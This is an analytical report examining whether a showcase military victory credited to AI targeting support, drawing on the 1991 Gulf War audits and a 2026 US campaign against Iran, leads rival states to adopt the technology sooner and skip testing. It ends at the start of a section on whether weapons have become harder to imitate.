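# Does a Visible Battlefield Success With AI Speed Up Rival Adoption and Weaken Caution?

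## The claim, its four steps and what would count as evidence

Governments study other countries' wars to learn which weapons and methods work. When one state wins quickly and in public with a new technology, officials and analysts often predict that the winner's potential opponents will rush to adopt it and, in their haste, skip some of the testing that makes a new weapon safe and reliable.

Two American campaigns supply most of the evidence. In early 1991 a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait after six weeks of bombing and about 100 hours of ground fighting, and lost only some 240 soldiers. Television showed the military's own videos of precision strikes, and according to Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, most observers concluded that technology now decided wars. On February 28, 2026, the United States opened an air and missile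 campaign against Iran. By the White House's count, it struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that merges intelligence from many sources and proposes targets.

In *Iran conflict as a testing ground for AI warfare systems*, BISI judged it very likely that China and Russia would accelerate their military AI programs. Scharre (2021) had already warned, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, that belief in an AI arms race could lead militaries to cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems, though he denied that such a race was under way, chiefly because military spending on AI was far too small. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, restate the general mechanism, in which rivals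 feel pressure to match a capability once a state fields or demonstrates it. They also concede that much of today's investment in autonomous systems may owe little to any particular war's demonstration, so this report separates the claim into steps before weighing it.

### The four steps

A *showcase success* is a military success that outsiders can see and widely credit to a particular technology. The state that wins it is the *demonstrator*, and a *rival* is a state that expects it may have to fight or deter the demonstrator. Spelled out, the claim is this:

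1. Rivals credit the success to the technology.
2. They adopt the technology sooner than they otherwise would have.
3. They gain the time by taking shortcuts.
4. The shortcuts cause failures that testing would have caught.

*Adoption* means bringing a technology into regular use with the training, doctrine and organization it needs. By this definition, France had not adopted the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, before its war with Prussia, even though it possessed the weapon. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) describes how the French army developed the gun in the 1860s in such secrecy that soldiers had little chance to work out how to use it, and it made almost no difference in the war.

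*Countering* means making a technology less effective instead of copying it. In 1991, American tank crews had thermal sights that let them find an exposed vehicle at night or through a sandstorm. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) shows that they could not find a tank properly concealed below ground level. Concealing a tank this way requires digging and discipline, but no new technology.

*Caution* is the willingness to accept delay or other drawbacks for testing, legal review, human checks or agreed limits. Militaries are cautious whenever they order equipment built to military specifications, which Scharre describes as sturdier than the commercial equivalent, even if it is bulkier, heavier or harder to use.

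A *shortcut* means dropping, waiving or postponing a testing, review or training step to field something sooner. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an airplane, is a well-documented case. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers.

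### What testing consists of

Test and evaluation is the set of trials and independent reviews that a weapon or software goes through before and during use. It begins with developmental trials, in which engineers check under controlled conditions whether the system does what its designers intended. AI targeting support, for example, is software that sifts intelligence and proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. Engineers might run it on images whose contents they already know, then count the missile launchers it misses and the trucks it mistakes for launchers.

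In operational trials, which come later, ordinary crews use the system in conditions that resemble combat, with bad weather, jammed radios and an opponent who hides and deceives. A program may learn little from a trial if the conditions or the equipment are unrealistic. The Pentagon approved early production of the Osprey in April 1997 based largely on operational tests that its own director of testing called "extremely artificial", according to Congress's audit agency, GAO. The aircraft in those tests were also not representative of the version then in development.

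Lawyers review whether forces can use the weapon lawfully and under what restrictions. For targeting software, the answer depends largely on whether a commander who relies on it can still tell soldiers from civilians. Finally, operators need training, which for AI has to cover how the system can fail. Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that human approval of targets could become "a mere formality" because people tend to trust a machine's output.

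Even a complete program of tests gives limited assurance for some AI systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that evaluation methods rest on assumptions about how a system behaves, and that agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence, weaken those assumptions by design. This affects the claim's last step because testing would have caught fewer failures.

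### Where the chain can break

A rival can credit a victory to technology and still not adopt that technology any sooner. In Malkasian's account, Russia and China both saw the 1991 war as a victory for technology, and they developed air defenses and long-range missiles to counter American strikes. Other states may want to copy an innovation but be unable to. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, interviewed in CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), argued that money and the capacity for organizational change limit which innovations a military can adopt. A rival may also have already been adopting the technology as fast as it could.

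Earlier adoption need not involve shortcuts. *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (2025) attributes part of the Pentagon's slowness with AI to a lack of flexible test environments. If that is right, a government that builds more of them will both adopt AI sooner and test it more thoroughly.

A military can also take shortcuts without adopting a technology any faster. The American F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet the program took 25 years to go from conception to operational deployment. Scharre uses the case to argue that adoption has many stages, that a military can move slowly through some and rush others, and that the danger for AI lies in the shortcuts rather than in when adoption begins. A fielding date is therefore poor evidence about caution, so whether adoption sped up and whether caution fell need separate answers.

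The link from shortcuts to failures is the hardest to establish. A skipped test might have been too unrealistic to expose the fault, or might have found nothing for other reasons. Failures also happen where nobody skipped anything. A 2019 RAND assessment, which Scharre cites, found the Pentagon's test processes "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". One hard case is the American missile that hit a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran campaign and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. A preliminary military assessment pointed to maps that did not show that the building had been converted to civilian use, and Klare describes AI's part in the strike as unclear. To count such a case under the fourth step, an investigator would have to identify the check that would have exposed the outdated map and show that someone dropped it to save time.

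Each step depends on the ones before it, so the whole sequence is less likely than any single step. If each step had, for illustration, a 70 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would follow a showcase success about one time in four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). This result covers only failures that start with another state's victory. Shortcuts have many other causes; the Osprey's program manager, for example, blamed a funding deadline.

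### One victory, three versions

To isolate the effect of visibility, suppose a state defeats a neighbor in a week with AI targeting support. The forces, software and losses are the same in every version of this case, and only what outsiders know and believe changes.

In one version, no outsider learns of the victory. Rivals continue their existing AI programs, and their progress over the following years serves as the baseline. In a second version, the victory is public, but analysts everywhere attribute it to years of hard training. Rivals are alarmed and spend more on exercises and instructors. They may also push all their weapons programs a little harder, including AI, because the winner now looks more dangerous. In the third version, the victory is public and the analysts credit AI.

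Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival would bring AI targeting support into regular use after ten years if the victory stayed secret, nine if the world credited training, and seven if the world credited AI. General alarm then speeds up adoption by one year, and the credit given to AI speeds it up by two more. Caution can be compared the same way. If the rival completes nine tenths of its planned trials in all three cases, adoption sped up but caution held steady.

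Observers of a battlefield success with AI could credit either the AI or the troops' training, since people have drawn both kinds of conclusion from a single war. The Dupuy Institute describes two schools of thought on the 1991 Gulf War, one crediting stealth aircraft, guided missiles and electronics, and the other mainly the training and skill of the coalition's troops. Biddle argued that neither factor explains the result alone.

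Real cases are more complicated than the thought experiment in at least three ways. First, a truly secret weapon would probably not produce the same victory. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, observes that such weapons tend to underperform when their users cannot practice under realistic conditions.

Rivals also usually know something about a weapon before it is used in combat. Mahnken lists five dates in a weapons program: its start, its public unveiling, its deployment, its first use in combat, and when an adversary learns its capabilities in detail. Most programs are made public when they start. Project Maven dates from 2017, so the Iran campaign could not have revealed its existence. In such cases, combat adds evidence that the weapon works, which Mahnken notes is unclear before its first use. Sometimes combat reveals both a weapon's existence and its effects, as in 1991, when the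 United States used a previously secret cruise missile that shorted out power lines with carbon fibers.

The last complication is that states demonstrating a capability choose much of what rivals see. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* finds that, in peacetime competition, states are more likely to disclose a secret capability when they doubt that the adversary can respond with countermeasures. Publicly known successes are therefore not a random sample. States also have some choice over what gets credit for a success. Two weeks into the Iran campaign, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer called Maven's work "revolutionary" at a conference held by Palantir, the company that makes Maven.

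### Three tests for the historical cases

We cannot observe what would have happened without the showcase, so the baseline has to come from other evidence, such as whether the change began before the showcase. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025. By 2026, AI had also become integral to modernizing targeting in China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* identifies the scale and pace of the strikes as what seems new in Iran. Timing matters for caution as well. The year before the campaign, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argued that AI companies, invoking an arms race, were already promoting faster military adoption with lower safety thresholds. A showcase can still speed up a trend that it did not start. Evidence of this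 would be a break in the trend, such as an earlier fielding date or the removal of a planned trial from the schedule.

States that were not rivals provide a comparison group. *Cultural foundations of military diffusion* (2006) distinguishes two routes by which new military practices spread, the demonstration effects of innovating states and social networks that cross borders. If allies and neutral countries took up AI targeting support as quickly as China and Russia did, then cheaper software, vendors' sales efforts and ideas shared among officers probably explain more than fear of the United States does. But allies watch the same war and want equipment that works with the demonstrator's, so equal change would count against rivalry as the cause without ruling out an effect from the demonstration itself.

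The remaining question is whether practice changed or only language. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched "Agent Network", a capability that will use AI agents to scan intelligence continuously and present options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". That promise doesn't show that testing has happened, just as a general's call for speed doesn't show that anyone has taken a shortcut. Better evidence would be units that train with a system, money spent, trials completed or waived, and operator courses that get longer or shorter. Where a military keeps its test records secret, the absence of reported shortcuts proves little either way.

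The demonstrator needs a separate account because victory affects it differently. It has its own records of what worked and reason to be confident, while its rivals have reason to be afraid. *The Long Shadow of the Gulf War* (Lissner 2016) describes how the United States invested more aggressively in stealth and precision weapons after 1991. The 2026 case fits the claim less well, because the Pentagon announced its strategy to become an "AI-first" force in January, as Notre Dame's Kroc Institute notes, and the bombing of Iran didn't begin until the end of February. If Washington relaxed a testing rule after the campaign, that would be evidence about the winner. It would bear on the claim about rivals only if Beijing or Moscow relaxed their own rules too.

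## What rivals can infer from one victory

The first step in the claim is that rivals credit a victory to a technology. Two teams of investigators later reviewed the American strike records from the 1991 war, and their findings can be used to check whether rivals had good reason to credit that victory to technology.

### What the world saw in 1991

Few people expected an easy win in the Gulf War. Tsukamoto, in *The Gulf War as a Harbinger of a Revolution in Military Affairs*, reports that many experts predicted 12,000 to 30,000 American deaths. Some casualty estimates ran as high as 45,000, according to the Mitchell Institute (2021). Actual casualties were below 400. Malkasian estimates that roughly one coalition soldier in 3,700 died, compared with two to five in every hundred in most earlier wars.

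Three weapons got much of the credit. The F-117 was a stealth aircraft, built to be hard for radar to detect. Laser-guided bombs steered toward a laser spot that an aircraft shone on the target. Tomahawk cruise missiles, fired from ships and submarines, attacked fixed targets without risking a pilot. Television viewers saw missiles fly through windows, and *Newsweek* predicted that the tape of the first air attack would be the image most Americans remembered from the war. *Lessons of the Gulf War* (Rochlin and Demchak, 1991) opens its analysis with the *Newsweek* passage.

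Defense Secretary Dick Cheney attributed the decisive victory "in large measure" to airpower, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Semifinal Verdict* (1992). The Pentagon's final report to Congress put the F-117's hit rate at 80 percent and the success rate of Tomahawk launches at 98 percent.

### What the auditors found

In August 1991, the U.S. Air Force commissioned its own study, the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), and gave it unusual freedom. Eliot Cohen of Johns Hopkins University directed a staff of civilians and officers who did not have to agree with the Air Force or with each other. They had no access to Iraqi records, and even the number of tanks the bombing had destroyed remained in dispute. But they compiled a detailed history of the strikes.

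Congress's auditors built on that history in GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), which matched the survey's records for 862 strategic targets with military intelligence's wartime damage assessments. Those assessments covered only 357 of the targets. The auditors counted an attack as fully successful if military intelligence concluded in its last assessment that the attack had met its objective and no further strike was necessary. They also interviewed 108 pilots and checked the Pentagon's and manufacturers' claims against the records.

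| Weapon | Claim after the war | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| F-117 | 80 percent of bombs dropped hit the target | 55 to 80 percent of bombs dropped; 41 to 60 percent of planned strikes |
| F-117, first night | Struck 37 important targets and collapsed Iraq's air defenses | Hit 21 of the 37; the defenses were weakened but still working on day five |
| Newest laser-guided bomb | "One target, one bomb" | In a sample of 20 targets, never fewer than two bombs and on average four |
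| Tomahawk | 98 percent of launches succeeded | About as many missiles failed to reach their targets as hit them |

The F-117 figures show that a reported success can look weaker once the records are checked. The wing that flew the aircraft recorded 1,677 hits, a hit rate of 80 percent. For 535 of those hits, about a third, the supporting video was missing or inconclusive, or other entries in the wing's own database conflicted with the claim. If every doubtful hit was a miss, the rate falls to about 55 percent. Some bombs counted as hits had landed as far as 540 feet from the aiming point. In peacetime training the wing had treated a miss of more than three feet as a gross error, but during the war it counted any bomb that had probably harmed the enemy as a hit.

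Of 2,271 planned F-117 strikes, 569 ended without a bomb dropped, 412 of them because of the weather. Aircraft therefore released bombs on about 75 percent of planned strikes. Multiplying this by the hit rate gives a range of 41 percent (0.75 × 0.55) to 60 percent (0.75 × 0.80) of planned strikes that hit their targets.

In its covering letter, GAO compared the Pentagon's 80 percent with this range of 41 to 60 percent, which makes the exaggeration look larger than it was. The Pentagon's figure was a percentage of bombs dropped, while the auditors' was a percentage of strikes planned. For bombs dropped, 80 percent was the top of the plausible range. A commander deciding how many aircraft to send would still need the lower numbers, because a canceled strike leaves the target standing.

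While the official classified analysis was still under way, the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf War's Workhorse Weapons Lose Accuracy Points in Analysis* reported that F-117s had hit their primary targets on about 60 percent of missions, where senior Air Force officers had estimated 90 percent. The analysis also found that Tomahawks had hit slightly more than half the time, compared with the 85 percent the Joint Chiefs of Staff had estimated in April 1991. The exact Tomahawk rates are still blacked out in GAO's public version.

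Only about 8 percent of the munitions were guided, but they accounted for 84 percent of the cost of munitions. A laser-guided bomb cost more than $30,000 on average, compared with $649 for an unguided one. Targets that were destroyed received an average of 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones.

Precision may still have mattered considerably. A small share of the bombs can do a large share of the damage, and GAO accepted that destroying a small, hard target took clearly fewer laser-guided bombs than unguided ones. The records can't establish how much each type contributed overall. Several kinds of aircraft often bombed the same target before anyone assessed the damage, so the auditors could seldom tell which weapon had caused it.

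### Weather, preparation and a weak opponent

The laser and infrared systems that aimed the guided weapons worked poorly through cloud, smoke, dust and even humid air. Pilots at medium and high altitude told the auditors that they sometimes could not distinguish a tank from a truck, or see whether an earlier attack had already hit it. The 1991 war was a hard test in this respect because it coincided with one of the region's longest spells of bad weather in recent history, according to the U.S. Air Force survey.

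Other theaters would be even harder. The cloud base over Baghdad has historically been at or below 3,000 feet only 9 percent of the time. GAO gives 33 percent for Osan in South Korea and 64 percent for St. Petersburg. Russian or Chinese planners had to allow for that difference when estimating how American laser-guided bombs would perform in a war closer to home.

Iraq made the attackers' work easier in other ways. Its air force mostly fled to Iran or hid, and Iraq did little to jam the coalition's weapons and sensors. Its air defense network, which American officials had described as state of the art, was designed for limited attacks from Iran or Israel, and strikes on a few key points could disrupt it. Many Iraqi soldiers at the front had low morale, and desertion was heavy even before the bombing began.

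The coalition also had nearly six months to get ready, and Rochlin and Demchak describe how it used that time. Specialists converted terrain data into a form that the Tomahawks' guidance computers could use. Helicopter crews worked out new procedures after crashes while flying low over flat desert with night-vision goggles. The Army stripped units in Germany and the United States of spare parts and skilled mechanics, and civilian experts flew in to fix what the mechanics could not. In combat the M1 tank was reportedly available 90 percent of the time, which reflected this effort as much as the tank's reliability. Rochlin and Demchak judged that the United States would probably have won even with fewer and less advanced weapons.

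Cohen and his colleague Thomas Keaney reached a related view. In Tsukamoto's summary, they pointed to three conditions behind the victory, none of which was a new weapon: the end of the Cold War let the United States concentrate its forces, the terrain and the makeup of Iraq's forces suited air attack, and Saddam Hussein underestimated his enemy and let it take the initiative.

### The Pentagon's reply

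The Defense Department did not dispute the audit's conclusions. It partially agreed with each of the three recommendations, which were to improve sensors, improve damage assessment and reconsider the planned mix of guided and unguided weapons. It said new munitions and several studies already under way would fix the shortcomings. It conceded that its report to Congress had contained "exaggerated information" about the F-117. But it argued that even if only two bombs in five were on target, this was "a quantum leap in bombing accuracy", which aircraft without guided weapons could not have repeated.

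That is a fair answer to anyone who concludes from the audit that precision strike failed. Air Force supporters were less restrained. *GAO Launches a Dud*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said it was hard to imagine worse military advice and complained that the auditors' 1996 summary had given the impression that stealth and guided weapons did no better than older, cheaper systems. The auditors did write that higher-cost aircraft were not generally more capable in this war. But they also wrote that the advanced systems' combat performance "may well have been unprecedented", though some of the claims were exaggerated.

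### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a military shows 300 strikes and none contains a visible error. Under the statistical *rule of three*, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. This is because, if each strike goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* strikes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*.

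If 300 strikes produce no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/300, or 1 percent. At that rate, a campaign against 13,000 targets, roughly the White House's count for the 2026 Iran campaign, would include 130 wrong targets. The 300 is a hypothetical number, and nothing here suggests that the actual rate in Iran was 1 percent, but 300 flawless strikes could not rule that rate out.

The same rule applies to the F-117's best-known achievement, which is that Iraq never shot down or damaged one. The aircraft dropped bombs on 1,702 planned strikes, so the rule gives an upper bound of about 1.8 aircraft hit per 1,000 strikes. The actual rate across all the aircraft GAO reviewed was 1.7. A perfect record over the whole war was therefore barely compatible with the F-117 being no safer than average. Its pilots attacked some of the best-defended targets in Iraq, which makes the record more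 impressive, but they flew only at night and at medium altitude, conditions in which other aircraft also had few losses.

The rule also assumes that the strikes shown are a random sample. If an official picked the 300 clips because they looked good, they show only that those 300 strikes looked good. The other 12,700 could contain any number of errors. Some errors also look perfect on film, because a bomb can land exactly where its crew aimed it and still destroy the wrong building. The F-117 wing's database lists one strike as a hit, with a remark that the bomb struck the wrong bunker.

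One victory is weak evidence that AI targeting support is reliable, because its most serious failures may be rare and may not show up in strike video. For example, the software might propose a building whose use has changed. Finding such failures requires many trials in which someone knows the right answer. A rival would also train its own software on different data and give it to different operators, so even if Beijing knew the American system's true error rate, it could infer little about a Chinese system's.

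### How far one easy win should move a belief

Besides error rates, rivals want to know whether the technology wins wars. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much they can learn about that from a single victory.

Take a rival that gives even odds to the proposition that precision strike is a decisive advantage. If it is, the chance of an easy win over an opponent like Iraq is, say, 90 percent. If it adds little, the chance is still 70 percent, because the winner has more aircraft, better-trained crews, many allies and half a year to prepare. All three inputs are illustrative. After an easy win, the probability that the technology is decisive becomes

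(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 0.56.

The victory raises the rival's confidence only from 50 percent to about 56 percent, because an easy win was likely either way. With these inputs, it would take nine independent victories like this one to raise that confidence above 90 percent.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 70 percent chance of an easy win without decisive technology. If that chance were only 30 percent, the same victory would raise the rival's belief to 75 percent, and if it were 10 percent, to 90 percent. The prewar casualty forecasts support these lower figures, because experts who expected tens of thousands of American casualties did not think an easy win was likely and had reason to be astonished by one.

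But the surprise could have come either from American weapons being better than the forecasters thought or from the Iraqi army being worse. Evidence for the second explanation appeared within weeks of the ceasefire, when Rochlin and Demchak noted that the coalition had seriously overestimated both the number of Iraqi troops in Kuwait and their stamina. An observer who learned this should have moved back toward the 70 percent and changed their mind less about the technology.

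### What publicity leaves out

Much of what foreign governments saw of the war was what the American military and its suppliers chose to release. This further weakens the inference, because an impressive video is evidence of a good weapon only if a mediocre weapon would have been less likely to produce one.

Even on the most pessimistic count by GAO's auditors, the F-117 wing had 1,142 hits with supporting video in the 1991 Gulf War. An Air Force press officer could have filled an evening of television with direct hits whether the true hit rate was 55 percent or 80 percent. Misses were harder to see, even for investigators with security clearances, because GAO found that some tapes were missing or mislabeled and that crews had recorded over others during the war.

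Companies with aircraft to sell overstated how well they worked in bad weather. Cloud, haze and smoke impaired the use of guided weapons by both the F-16 and the A-6 attack aircraft, and in bad weather their crews had to fall back on less accurate unguided bombs aimed by radar. Yet in annual reports and advertisements, General Dynamics presented the F-16 as ready for any mission "no matter what the weather", and Grumman wrote that its A-6 had destroyed targets "in any weather, day or night". The Army also scaled back its early claims for the Patriot missile after the war.

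The armed services were also competing for money. In its postwar account, which PBS republished, the Air Force pointed out that it had flown 59 percent of all sorties with half of the aircraft and taken only 38 percent of the losses. It also promoted the F-117 as the only airplane that planners dared send over downtown Baghdad. In fact, planners had assigned 96 F-16s to targets in the heart of the city for the third day of the war. Bad weather stopped most of them, and two F-16s from that day's largest raid were lost. After that, planners used only F-117s and cruise missiles against downtown targets. The Air Force's claim was wrong about the first days and roughly right about the rest of the war, but a foreign reader of its publicity could not have known that.

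Publicity can even change which weapons a military uses. The United States fired no Tomahawks after February 1. The Air Force's survey offered two explanations: cost, and the possibility that television coverage of daylight strikes in Baghdad had become unacceptable in Washington.

### What combat can teach all the same

Rivals still had reason to study the war, because test ranges cannot reproduce fear, confusion or an enemy who is trying to kill the people running the equipment. The U.S. Air Force survey repeats the historian Michael Howard's comparison of peacetime soldiers to a surgeon who practices on dummies all his life for one real operation. The auditors also valued the war as evidence because it used large numbers of weapons from all four American services together, which no operational test had done. They treated the combat data as an extension of the Pentagon's test results.

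The war also exposed weaknesses on the winning side. American aircrews had trained to attack at low altitude, but within days commanders banned most of them from doing so because of Iraqi guns and shoulder-fired missiles. The ban and the suppression of Iraqi radar defenses cut the number of aircraft lost or damaged from 6.2 a day to about 1.5, but bombing from higher up was less accurate. Damage assessment was also too slow to keep up with the strikes. A rival that studied these problems could learn where American precision strike was weak, which would be more useful for countering it than for copying it.

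Rivals also had to judge how the weapons would develop, which an audit of the 1991 versions could not show. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-term military comparisons, likened the Gulf War to the Battle of Cambrai in 1917. According to Tsukamoto, the British used tanks there on a large scale for the first time and achieved little, partly because the machines were primitive. Two decades later Germany built a new way of war around tanks, so an observer who judged them by their results at Cambrai would have badly underestimated their effect in 1940. By the time of the audit, the American services were already buying satellite-guided bombs, which work through cloud. A rival could therefore reasonably take precision strike more seriously than the 1991 hit rates justified. Marshall warned that the American debate put too much weight on technology and too little on the new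 methods and organizations needed to exploit it.

Finally, a capable intelligence service has more evidence than the news provides. It can photograph bomb damage from satellites, question officers from the losing side and compare the results with what it knew before. But even with access to the American strike records, GAO could not assign most of the damage to particular weapons, and a foreign service without those records would struggle to work out hit rates. It might learn more about the loser's mistakes, especially if it already knew the loser's army well.

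The better a rival's intelligence, the less a showcase victory should change its mind. Soviet officers were already arguing before the war that guided weapons and information technology were transforming the battlefield, and Marshall developed his own ideas partly by studying theirs. Suppose such an officer had thought it 80 percent likely that precision strike was decisive. With the same illustrative inputs as before, an easy win over Iraq would have raised his estimate only to about 84 percent.

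However, governments may act before audits are published. China revised its military strategy in 1993 to prepare for high-technology war, but GAO did not publish its detailed findings until June 1997.

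## When states copy a weapon, counter it or leave it

A government that credits another state's victory to a technology can copy the technology, counter it, seek an ally that has it, or decline to compete. The claim's second step holds only if rivals copy the technology sooner than they otherwise would have.

### Why competition should produce copies

Realism, the school of international relations that explains states' behavior mainly by competition for security, predicts that states will copy their rivals' weapons. In the classic argument, from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), no higher authority protects states from each other, so a state that falls behind militarily risks defeat. Rivals therefore imitate the most capable state's innovations, and over time their forces come to look alike.

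João Resende-Santos developed this into a theory that a threatened state copies the military with the best record in recent wars, and that it copies faster and more thoroughly when the threat is greater. He studied Argentina, Brazil and Chile. Prussia's victory over France in 1871 made the German army the model, and in 1885 Chile hired a German officer, Emil Körner, to rebuild its own army. Argentina, Chile's rival, brought in German instructors around 1900. Brazil sent officers to train in Germany before the First World War and hired a French military mission after Germany lost.

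This history is good evidence that victory affects whom states copy, but weaker evidence that it makes them copy sooner. Fourteen years passed between Prussia's victory and Körner's arrival, and Resende-Santos attributes the timing mainly to threats within South America.

The South Americans copied mainly a way of organizing an army. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, writes that every country in Europe had access to railroads, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to project power quickly, and other militaries then reorganized to do the same. Horowitz adds that research since Waltz has found imitation far more complicated than Waltz suggested. Militaries also copy for reasons other than competition. Horowitz cites Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army after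 independence, which shows that militaries often mimic stronger ones even when it does not serve their interests.

### What copying requires

Horowitz's own theory starts from how hard an innovation is to copy. His book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) deals with major military innovations, meaning large changes in how wars are fought that help leading militaries turn resources into power more efficiently. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, an innovation starts to spread at a *demonstration point*, when a first mover's action makes its full potential reasonably clear to other states. For nuclear weapons, this was the bombing of Hiroshima.

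Other states can then adopt the innovation, counter it, change their alliances or become neutral. Two requirements shape their choice. The first is *financial intensity*, the money an innovation requires, which depends mainly on the cost per unit and is lower if the technology also has civilian uses. The second is *organizational capital*, a military's ability to change its doctrine, education and training. The more money or organizational capital an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads and the less likely any given state is to attempt it. A state that attempts it succeeds only if it has more of both than the innovation requires.

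Flexibility is hard to measure, so Horowitz uses three indicators. He reads a military's internal documents to judge how broadly it defines its task. The US Marines, for example, define theirs more broadly than the Army does, so they should find it easier to adopt new things. He uses budgets to see how much a military spends on experiments. He measures organizational age by counting the years since the last regime change or lost major war, assuming that older organizations are more rigid.

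By the age indicator, a military becomes more flexible when it loses a war, but not when it watches another military lose one. This fits poorly with the claim about showcases, because it implies that the 1991 war should have increased the flexibility of Iraq's army more than that of any army that only watched.

Horowitz chose four cases that combine the two requirements in different ways:

| Innovation | Money needed | Organizational change needed | Main responses |
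|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships after 1906 | Medium | Medium | Naval powers copied them |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | A few states built them; many that could have done so relied on an alliance with the United States |
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Very few copied it; most countered it |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Newer terrorist groups adopted it; some established ones did not |

The theory explains which states can adopt an innovation, but largely assumes that states want to respond. Every innovation in the table had a demonstration point, so comparing the four cases cannot show how much longer states would have taken to act without one.

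The Yale reviewer considers this neglect of demand a serious weakness. North Korea has one of the world's poorest economies but still acquired nuclear weapons, apparently because it wanted them badly enough. Countries typically spend between 1 and 10 percent of national income on their militaries, so a frightened government may be able to increase its military spending several times over. A showcase could then speed up adoption both by making a weapon more attractive and by freeing the money to buy it.

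### Battleships and aircraft carriers

The Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. Its main battery consisted entirely of heavy guns, and its turbine engines made it faster than earlier battleships. Older ships immediately looked outclassed, although *Dreadnought* had not fought a battle.

According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, this helped newer naval powers such as Germany because Britain's lead consisted largely of older ships, which the new type made much less valuable. In an example with invented numbers, Britain has 40 older battleships and Germany has 20, a two-to-one lead. If those ships become nearly worthless, and Britain then builds four new ships a year while Germany builds three, Britain's lead after five years will be 20 to 15.

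Germany could also afford the ships and already had a battle fleet, so it had relatively little to reorganize. The case fits both Waltz's and Horowitz's theories. But some of the change would have happened without *Dreadnought*, since the United States had designed battleships with only heavy main guns before it entered service.

Aircraft carriers spread very differently. Britain invented them, but the Royal Navy was so committed to battleships that it first valued carriers almost entirely as bases for spotter planes. According to Horowitz, the United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and realized that a carrier's aircraft could be a striking force of their own.

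The Pacific War then gave carrier warfare about as public a demonstration as any weapon has had, but few states copied it. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China's navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent. Carriers are expensive, and it is very difficult to launch and recover aircraft at sea while coordinating with the rest of a fleet. Most countries have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, which Strategic Studies Quarterly quotes Horowitz as calling "a vastly more preferred strategy".

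Competition alone does not easily explain why states under the same kind of pressure copied one warship but countered another. Adoption-capacity theory does better, though critics question how it classifies the results. The Yale Review of International Studies objects that Horowitz defines carrier adoption so strictly that France does not qualify, even though it operates a carrier with aircraft catapults. The review also warns of circular reasoning. If the main evidence that the Soviet navy lacked organizational capacity is its failure with carriers, that lack cannot also explain the failure.

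### The dispute over 233 terrorist groups

Horowitz's largest statistical test examined the adoption of suicide bombing by 233 terrorist groups. The tactic is cheap, but a group that adopts it must find people willing to kill themselves and accept losing members with useful skills. Horowitz argued that established groups would find this change harder, and he found that older groups were less likely to adopt the tactic. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA never used it, while al-Qaeda did.

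In 2014 the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli challenged that result. Horowitz replied, and in *Authors' Response* the Gillis stood by their three objections.

They first argued that size measures rigidity better than age does, because much of the management research behind Horowitz's theory is about the difficulties of large firms. Horowitz answered that his theory drew on a wider literature and gave no reason to expect size to matter.

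The Gillis' second objection was that Horowitz had not measured age. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year counted as 23 years old. The result therefore showed that recently founded groups were more likely to use suicide bombing. Of the 41 groups that did, 18 had formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and some may have formed because of them. Horowitz replied that what mattered was whether a group existed before the tactic's debut in 1981, and he ran new tests excluding groups that had disbanded before 1987. The Gillis responded that these tests still could not distinguish flexible groups from groups that had organized themselves around suicide attacks from the start.

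The third objection was that Horowitz had treated every group that did not adopt the tactic as unable to, when some may not have wanted to. The Gillis used the number of armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army as a rough measure of incentive, reasoning that heavily armored forces are harder to attack by ordinary means. When they included it, Horowitz's key variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz objected that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, so the number of tanks is a poor measure of their incentives. The Gillis conceded that their measure was imperfect.

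The objections weaken this test more than the theory. The Gillis accept that organizational difficulties slow the spread of military innovations in general, and they found such difficulties in drone warfare. Their criticism also supports another reading of the data. Groups active after 2001 had seen far more suicide attacks than groups that disbanded in the 1980s, so they may have adopted the tactic because they had watched others use it. That would be a demonstration effect, although it may have worked partly by inspiring new groups to form, which has no close parallel among states.

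### Whether weapons have become harder to imitate

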